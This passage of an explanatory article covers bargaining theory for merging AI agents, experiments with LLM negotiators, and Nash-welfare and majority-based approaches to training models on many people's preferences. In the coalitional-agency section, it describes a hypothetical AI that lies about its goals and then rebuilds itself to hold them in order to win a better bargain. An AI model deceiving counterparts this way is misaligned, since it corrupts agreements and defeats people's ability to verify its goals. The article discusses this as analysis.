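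The theorem assumes that the two sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It doesn't determine which starting weights to agree on, and some choices would leave one side worse off than if it had refused. If one side makes a run of bad predictions, its utility may get almost no weight. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if both sides are still willing to honour them after the implicit bets have been settled.

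### Coalitional agency

Supporters of coalitional agency, an approach proposed online in 2025, doubt that merging agents should create a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. In their example, Alice and Bob value cakes in proportion to how many they get. Such a successor gives every cake to whichever of them has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to how the cakes are divided, and the slightest incentive could lead it to give them all to one person. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to choose the successor's goal, but the loser would then have a strong incentive to break the deal.

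One critic replied that people with such utilities should welcome the indifferent successor. For example, suppose it has 12 bags of flour. A cake for one person takes one bag and a cake for the other takes two, and each is equally likely to be the one whose cakes take less flour. The successor uses all the flour for that person, who gets 12 cakes, so in advance each expects 6. If it divided the flour equally, one would get 6 cakes and the other 3, and each would expect only 4.5. Random differences in how much flour the cakes take therefore have the same effect as the coin toss. The proposal's defenders accept this for ideal bargainers but think that such deals break down easily in practice. Once it is known whose cakes take less flour, the person left without cake has the same incentive to back out as the loser of a coin toss.

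Another critic argued that merging agents will want to reach the frontier, where every point maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The critic added that the frontier will usually be curved if the agents' interests are more complicated than wanting cake. The reply was that real coalitions often cannot build an efficient successor. For example, a married couple could avoid inconsistent decisions if one spouse made all of them and took the other's interests into account. But the other spouse could not be sure that this would continue, so both keep some power and accept some inefficiency.

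Members can also gain by lying about their utilities or about what they could get without an agreement. Critch raises the same problem for jointly owned AI systems. Suppose Alice and Bob use the Nash solution to divide 10 cakes, and each could get 2 without an agreement. If both are honest, they get 5 each. If Alice convinces Bob that she could get 4 without him, the solution maximises $(x-4)(8-x)$, where $x$ is her number of cakes, and she gets 6.

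AI systems might be able to prove their goals in ways that people can't. In one scheme, both sides watch as a replacement for each system is built, and each original then hands over its resources and shuts down. The original can no longer back out, and both sides know what its replacement will pursue. However, a system could falsely claim that it gets very angry without cake, and then build a replacement that really does, because the better bargain might be worth the change in goals. Some participants in the debate suggested inferring a system's real goals from its training history, but others expected deception to improve as fast as detection. The scheme also requires goals that both sides can read in the code, so it wouldn't work for a neural network that nobody can interpret.

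Under coalitional agency, members should therefore bargain over a decision procedure and choose one that gives them little reason to lie or leave. When two people share a cake, for instance, one can cut it and the other choose. The proposal for larger coalitions is to use prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions to assign the right to carry out a plan, and votes to decide on values. Members could vote by random ballot, which selects each member's favourite option with a probability equal to that member's share of the vote.

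Under random ballot, nobody gains by misreporting their favourite, and the paperclip and staple systems would get the even odds they wanted. But random ballot can't choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. If Ann and Bob each get a utility of 1 from their own favourite, 0 from the other's and 0.9 from a compromise, random ballot gives them an expected utility of 0.5 each. Every weighted sum with positive weights ranks the compromise higher. The claim that bargaining agents would arrive at procedures like these is still a hypothesis, and its supporters present it as one.

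### Bargaining between hypotheses within one system

A single AI system can face a similar problem if it is unsure which goal to pursue. Geometric UDT, another 2025 proposal, combines the Nash product with updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent keeps to the policy that looked best in advance.

Suppose a system thinks that humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and it will soon be able to find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The obvious policy is to find out and act accordingly, which is worth 95 on average, whereas always making rainbows is worth only 50.

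Now suppose that each possible set of values gives equal weight to what the system does and what it would have done if the other set had been correct. Always making rainbows then scores 200 if humans value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies, an average of 100. Finding out first still averages 95. An updateless system that maximises expected utility would therefore make rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

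Geometric UDT treats the two hypotheses as bargainers. Their disagreement point is what each would get from a system that acts on what it learns, which is 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies. The system chooses the policy with the highest product of gains over this point. In this example neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the system acts on what it learns.

With other numbers, the hypotheses can trade. If rainbows were three times as easy to make in the world where humans value puppies, the best bargain would be to make only puppies in the rainbow world and spend two thirds of the resources on rainbows in the puppy world. The hypotheses would then get 200 and 120.

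The system stays within the vNM axioms because it uses the product only once, to choose a policy. That policy is efficient, so it maximises expected utility for some set of weights on the hypotheses, and the system adopts those weights in place of its original probabilities. In the example with trade, the weights are 3/13 for rainbows and 10/13 for puppies. Under these weights, the chosen policy only ties for the highest expected utility, as is usual on a straight frontier. Garrabrant's couple instead ranks every plan by the product, and so violates independence.

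One critic thought that always making rainbows was correct, since the two worlds matter equally under both hypotheses and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The reply was that if humans do value puppies, this policy is an avoidable disaster. A separate problem is that when one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, no policy can benefit both. The product then never rises above 0, even if a policy would benefit every other hypothesis and leave these two unaffected.

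### How AI agents bargain now

Experiments in 2026 showed how close current language models come to efficient and fair agreements when they bargain with each other. The models were not merged into a successor, so what a merged system would maximise is still a matter of theory.

In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had models act as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks, such as renting an apartment. Each agent knew only its own priorities and could trade the price against other terms, such as the length of the lease. The score for a deal depended partly on the Nash product. A change in price gives one side as much utility as it takes from the other, so the frontier is a straight line, and the Nash solution maximises the total gain and splits it equally.

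The agents almost always reached agreement, and only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model. But on average their deals captured only 57% to 67% of the largest possible total gain. At most 8.9% of any model's agreements were both close to the frontier and reasonably fair, even though the fairness test allowed splits as uneven as about 72 to 28. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but many of those were lopsided.

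*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also uses the Nash solution as a benchmark, for agents that haggle only over price. Any deal captures the whole gain, so the distance from the Nash solution measures only how equally the agents share it. Even a perfect score on such tests would not show that a pair of agents violates independence, because an equally weighted sum of their utilities also ranks the Nash point tied for first.

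Some inefficient deals come from settling for an equal division. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. The agents had different projects, so unequal amounts would have been better.

Dai assumed that AI systems would refuse any merger that left them worse off. Current models refuse offers that do so in some settings. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a model represent three groups, each of which could veto a plan. The representatives approved all 37 offers that benefited every group. In the 83 cases where one group would have lost points, that group's representative voted against the offer. But the proposer made an offer that benefited every group in only 6 of 60 games, although picking a plan at random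 would have done so about half the time. When the proposer could see how many groups gained from each plan, the number rose to 31.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), however, 15.1% of the deals that models accepted left an agent worse off. The models' contracts were fairly efficient when nothing was uncertain, but fell further behind those of a mathematical model of a negotiator as uncertainty increased.

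More capable models may not share more fairly. A Princeton thesis, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), compared agents' shares with the Nash solution in two kinds of game, dividing items and negotiating diplomatic accords. It found signs in both that stronger agents exploited weaker ones. In a study with the same title, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. More capable agents increased the total gain but also took more from weaker opponents.

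Misrepresentation is already profitable in some of these negotiations. A company that delegates bargaining to an AI agent can instruct it, at no cost, to act more patient than the company is. In the supply-chain negotiations simulated in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), the patience written into the agents' prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in the division of gains that the analysis could explain.

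## What follows for training one AI system on many people's preferences?

Each AI agent in the negotiations represented one side, but a single chatbot trained for the public serves many users, and its developer has to decide how it should respond when they want different things. Developers who use the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), settle this without an explicit rule for combining preferences.

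### From comparisons to a single reward

In RLHF, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, which assigns each response $y$ a number $r(y)$, so that differences in reward predict the choices. In the usual Bradley-Terry model, a person picks $y$ over $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

If 60% of people prefer response a to response b, for example, the best fit makes the reward of a higher by 0.41.

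The developer then trains the language model to earn a high average reward. For a given prompt, the model's policy $\pi$ is a lottery over responses, and its average reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y).$$

This is the expected-utility formula, with the reward as the utility. A mixture of responses can never score higher than its best response, so a fixed reward cannot represent a strict preference for randomising.

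Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ determines how much the reward counts. The penalty makes the objective nonlinear in the probabilities, so it can favour a mixture, but not because the mixture is fair. If responses $a$ and $b$ have equal rewards and the starting model produces $a$ 90% of the time, so does the trained model. If the starting model produces each half the time and 60% of people prefer $a$, the trained model produces $a$ 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 98% of the time when $\beta$ is 10.

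Maximising a single reward also does not guarantee maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the form of the reward model, the rewards rank responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. In the earlier example, three people each want an item worth 1, and the alternative is a substitute worth 0.2 to each of them. The substitute wins two thirds of its comparisons, so it gets the highest reward, although all three would prefer an equal lottery for the item. If the reward model has a restricted form, such as a linear function of given features, it can rank one response above another that everyone prefers.

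### Averaging before or after combining

Suppose the developer learns a separate reward for each user. Ann and Bob ask the same question, and the model can give a response worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, or one worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob. As with the indivisible item, choosing between the two by a coin flip maximizes the product of their expected rewards, at 0.25. But if we multiply the rewards within each response before averaging, every policy scores 0.

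The same choice arises in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent earns several kinds of reward at once. To compare policies, researchers scalarise the returns, which means that they turn a list of total rewards $R$ into one number with a function $f$. They can do this in two orders:

- Scalarised expected return (SER): $f(E[R])$.
- Expected scalarised return (ESR): $E[f(R)]$.

If each kind of reward belongs to a different user, SER is an ex ante rule and ESR is an ex post rule. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that ESR maximises expected utility, but that SER is more common in research on single agents. When $f$ is a weighted sum, SER and ESR give the same result.

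Otherwise, the order can change which policy is best. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy has 1.5 times the other's expected return on both objectives, but its scalarised return is 0 in every run. SER favours the first policy and ESR favours the second.

The appropriate order depends on whether people experience an average over many outcomes or a single outcome. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) recommends ESR for a medical treatment plan, since each patient cares about their own balance of benefits and side effects, not the average over all patients. SER suits a policy that runs many times and whose returns add up. Both cases can arise with a chatbot. Someone who has it draft emails every day gets something close to the average, while someone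 who asks once about an alarming symptom gets a single response.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that only SER guarantees fair treatment when $f$ is non-linear. This claim assumes the ex ante view of fairness, so it is open to Fleurbaey's objection that expected returns can be equal even if every actual result is unequal. SER is also harder to train for because it does not break down into the separate rewards for each step that standard reinforcement learning requires.

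### When the policy has to randomise

A developer who maximises the product of expected rewards does not always need random responses. If some response is worth 0.6 to both Ann and Bob, that response beats the coin flip. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) proves that random policies extend the Pareto frontier only if the frontier of non-random policies lacks the right curvature and so leaves gaps that mixing policies can fill.

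A model can also favour different people on different prompts instead of randomising. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same disagreement about two equally common prompts. A policy that always favours Ann on one and Bob on the other gives each an expected utility of 0.5. With three equally common prompts, the best deterministic policy favours one person on two prompts and the other on the third, so the product of their expected utilities is 2/9, or about 0.22. With only one prompt, the product is 0 unless the model randomises.

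A model that remembers past conversations could favour different users in turn instead of choosing at random. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes a similar agent that uses one policy in one episode and another in the next. Maximizing the Nash product therefore requires randomness when users disagree about a single prompt, no response is a good compromise, and the model cannot remember whom it favoured last time.

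### Training for Nash welfare or the worst-off group

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) keep a separate reward for each party (a person or a group) and choose one policy for all of them. The policy can maximise the sum of the parties' expected rewards, their product (Nash welfare) or the lowest expected reward.

In their example, half of the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Each pair of responses splits the population evenly, so a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the three. With a separate reward for each half, the product of the two rewards is 0.25 for B and 0 for A and C. A coin toss between A and C would also score 0.25, and it would beat B if B were worth only 0.45 to each half. But the paper's results on Nash welfare consider only policies that do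 not randomise, which excludes the coin toss.

Because the rewards come from limited data, the method scores each policy using the least favourable rewards that are still plausible. Zhong and colleagues prove that, if the comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough, the welfare loss shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons per party.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train for the worst-off group. Their method sorts users into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and repeatedly updates the language model to help whichever group has the lowest expected reward. They tested it on Tulu2-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4 simulating users from two groups. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's responses to 50 prompts beat the original model's:

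| Training | Win rate for group A | Win rate for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off group's reward | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, A outnumbers B ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because the new method also learned from equal numbers of users. Group B gained 8 points and group A lost nothing. Fifty prompts are too few for small differences to be reliable, but the second group also did better in two other pairs of groups. The single reward model predicted 70% of the minority's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the minority was outnumbered ten to one.

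In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), standard RLHF agreed with the best-served group's judgements 56.2% of the time and with the worst-served group's 40.3%. Learning separate rewards reduced this gap from 15.9 points to 9.6. Agreement rose by 27.6 and 32.8 points for two minority groups and by 7.3 points for the majority. These figures imply that the majority became the worst-served group despite its gain.

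Training on the lowest group's reward does not always raise that reward the most. *APPA* (2026) compares three ways to combine groups' rewards when training models on survey questions: averaging them, taking the lowest, and using an adaptive method. Taking the lowest made the groups' scores fairly equal, but the worst-off group consistently scored lower than under the adaptive method. On one test, the worst-off group scored 0.81 to 0.84 under the adaptive method, up from 0.66 to 0.72 before training.

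Another approach breaks a non-linear objective into a series of weighted sums, which are easier to maximise. *Projection Optimization* (2025) proves that this process converges to the best policy. The paper tests it with groups that give different weights to helpfulness and harmlessness, and measures how far the results fall from a target. The method came closer than a version of MaxMin-RLHF for four of the five weightings. With equal weights, its distance from the target was 0.015, compared with 0.261 for MaxMin-RLHF.

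Some methods use the Nash product for other purposes. *TriAlign* (2026) adds a term inspired by Nash welfare to the average reward, so that training doesn't neglect weaker social groups. *GTAlign* (2025) maximises the square root of a product of two utilities, but they are the user's and the language model's.

### A lottery over texts that no group can block

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies the Nash product to lotteries over statements that a language model could write on behalf of people who disagree. A person's utility for a statement is the probability that a model prompted with that person's opinion would write it. The method finds the lottery with the highest product of expected utilities, then computes the probability of each successive word or word fragment that would produce this lottery.

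The chosen lottery is in the "ex ante core", which means that no group would do better with its proportional share of the probability. Suppose two of three people want statement x and the third wants y. The third person could use their share to give y a probability of 1/3. A policy that always produces x gives y no probability, so it is outside the core. Maximizing the Nash product gives x a probability of 2/3 and y 1/3.

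The general proof uses the weights in a Nash bargain. If $g_i$ is person $i$'s expected utility at the Nash point and $u_i$ is their expected utility from any other lottery, the ratios $u_i/g_i$ add up to at most $n$, the number of people. Suppose a group of $s$ people could do better with its share. Then $(s/n)u_i$ would be at least $g_i$ for every member and greater for at least one. Their ratios alone would add up to more than $n$, which is impossible.

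Blair and Larson confirmed this in a small simulated example. As opinions became more polarised, groups had more to gain by blocking the policy with the highest total utility, but they never gained by blocking the Nash policy. The number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length, so Blair and Larson restrict the choice to a smaller set for longer texts. The guarantee applies only within that set.

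When users need a single statement, Blair and Larson switch to improving its fit for the person it fits worst. They measure fit by perplexity, which is lower when a model prompted with someone's opinion assigns the statement a higher probability. In three scenarios, the highest perplexity for any participant averaged 2.87 with their best search method and 6.35 when they picked the best of four ordinary samples. The search optimised this measure, so the result doesn't show that real participants would prefer its statements. Blair and Larson recommend treating the statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

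### Majority preference as the target

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF) is a training method that seeks a Nash equilibrium between two policies and does not use the Nash bargaining product. Each policy scores higher the more often people prefer its responses to the other's, and at equilibrium neither can raise its score by changing alone. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats in majority comparison.

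*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests a method of this kind against RLHF on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, using 2,048 simulated comparisons between colours. Two fifths of the simulated people ranked red first, green second and blue third, and the rest ranked blue first, red second and green third. RLHF trained the model to answer red almost every time, although a majority preferred blue. When green was removed from the options, RLHF switched to blue. The majority-based method chose blue in both cases. When the preferences formed a cycle, the majority-based method chose each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour.

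A majority-based method randomises only when no option beats all the others, so it does not protect a minority in a simple two-way disagreement. Suppose 60 users want one response and 40 want another, and each response is worth 1 to the users who want it and 0 to the rest:

| Objective | Probability of the majority's response |
|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 100% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% |
| Nash product over all 100 users | 60% |
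| Nash product over the two groups | 50% |
| Lowest expected reward | 50% |

The third and fourth rows differ because the product gives each party equal weight, whatever its size. A developer who sorts users into groups before maximising the product is therefore deciding how much each person counts.

Majority-based training can, unexpectedly, give a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF when a developer wants to maximise total utility but sees only comparisons. Comparisons do not show how strongly people feel, so no method can always find the best policy. Halpern and colleagues compare methods by the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average reward to the average reward the trained policy delivers. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. For large $\eta$, the worst-case ratio for NLHF is about $\eta/2$, the lowest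 that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. For RLHF without a penalty, it is at least about $\eta$.

How much NLHF helps in practice depends partly on how often preferences form cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles are almost certain under a standard random model of preferences. Real preferences may be less varied than this model assumes. In the summarisation experiments of *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a model that can represent cycles predicted about 78% of people's choices, while a reward model, which cannot, predicted about 76%.

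Training is also harder than the theory suggests. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that the usual iterative version can learn extremely slowly when the penalty is weak, because it explores too few alternatives. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their corrected version did better than the RLHF and NLHF methods they compared it with. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some proposed links between language-model training and social choice are not yet settled practice.

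### Choosing the zero point

To use the Nash product, a developer has to decide what counts as no gain for each party. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that designers must specify this fallback but usually leave it implicit. For a chatbot, the fallback could be a refusal to answer, the previous version of the model, or a world without the chatbot.

Comparisons do not settle this, because adding a constant to every reward leaves all the differences unchanged. Zhong and colleagues add a constant large enough to keep all rewards positive, and acknowledge that its size can affect which policy is best. Suppose one response gives Ann and Bob rewards of 4 and 0.5, and another gives each of them 2. The products are 2 and 4, so the equal response wins. If we add 10 to every reward, the products are 147 and 144, and the unequal response wins. In general,

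$$(C+u_1)(C+u_2) = C^2 + C(u_1+u_2) + u_1u_2,$$

so the larger the constant $C$, the more closely the product follows the sum. A developer could describe the objective as Nash welfare and still get nearly the same policy as by adding up rewards.

If the zero point is an actual fallback, there may be no policy that makes everyone better off. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) considers a developer who sends each request to one of several versions of a model at random. Stakeholders accept or reject each mixture of versions, for example based on its average rate of harmful replies or unnecessary refusals. One demanding stakeholder can rule out every mixture. Keeping the old version does not avoid the problem, because stakeholders judge that option too.

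### Comparing users and trusting their answers

Adding people's rewards together requires a common scale. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't provide one, because its unit depends on how consistently each person chooses. If Ann picks a over b 90% of the time and Bob picks b over a 60% of the time, their fitted reward differences are 2.20 and 0.41. Ann's preference then counts more than five times as much as Bob's in the sum, although Bob may only have been less careful.

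The Nash product avoids this problem because each user's utility can be measured in a different unit. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) mentions in the product's favour that rescaling everyone's utilities by the same constant makes no difference, but this is a weaker property that the sum also has.

Egalitarian objectives also need more information from each person, because they depend on how the gains are spread. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of user and how common each type is.

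Users may also misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that people can sometimes gain by lying under both MaxMin-RLHF and the cautious welfare method of Zhong and colleagues. Under the latter, one strategic participant can in the worst case make the final policy almost arbitrarily bad. For an example of how lying can help, suppose a rule maximises the reward of the worst-off person, and Ann and Bob each value their favourite response at 1 and the other's at 0. If both are honest, the rule gives each favourite a probability of 1/2. If Bob claims that his is worth only 0.5 to him, the rule gives it a probability of 2/3 to make up for his apparently lower reward.

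### Would users accept random answers?

Language models' output is already partly random, so many users are used to variation. They may welcome it when they ask for a story, and Halpern and colleagues suggest that sampling from several policies could help in creative work. Contradictory answers to a question about medicine or law are harder to defend.

A user who gets an unwelcome response also cannot easily tell that it came from a fair lottery, much like Bob when the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. Users who value a chance in itself may accept this, but a user who wants one good answer gains little from having had a chance at a better one. *First-See-Then-Design* leaves designers to judge whether random decisions are morally acceptable, even where they would improve the trade-off between performance and fairness.

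Sometimes a model can avoid the lottery by asking the user what they want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, measure a user's utility as the number of features the response gets right minus the number of questions the user answers. Asking about a feature guarantees that the response gets it right. Suppose a response has ten features, and 95% of users want one version of all ten while 5% want the opposite. If the model guesses the majority's version, most users get 10 and the rest get 0, for an average of 9.5. If it asks one question, it learns which version the user wants and everyone gets 9. Guessing is better under the sum, but asking is better under both the Nash product and the worst-off rule. Personalised responses also remove the conflict when one user's response does not affect anyone else, but they do not help when users need a shared answer, such as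 a joint statement or a common policy on harmful requests.

### The case for a weighted sum

A weighted sum avoids several of these difficulties. It does not need a zero point, it gives the same result in either order of averaging, and it can be split into rewards for individual steps. It is also less sensitive to extreme cases. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) uses a sum partly because one person with a welfare of 0 makes both the product and the lowest value 0, regardless of everyone else's welfare.

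The sum works well when people care about different things. Suppose 60 users and 40 users disagree about two equally common prompts. Each user in the larger group values getting their way at 1 on the first prompt and 0.2 on the second, and the values are reversed for the smaller group. The larger group wins the first prompt by 60 to 8, and the smaller group wins the second by 40 to 12. Each user then gets a total of 1. If the model instead sided with the larger group 60% of the time and the smaller group 40% of the time on both prompts, users in the larger group would get 0.72 and those in the smaller group 0.48. But the developer has to know how strongly people feel to find the better policy, because the larger group would win both prompts if only majority preferences counted.

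If both groups care equally about every prompt, maximizing the sum always selects the response the larger group prefers. As with the paperclip and staple systems, changing the weights can reverse this result but cannot produce a compromise.
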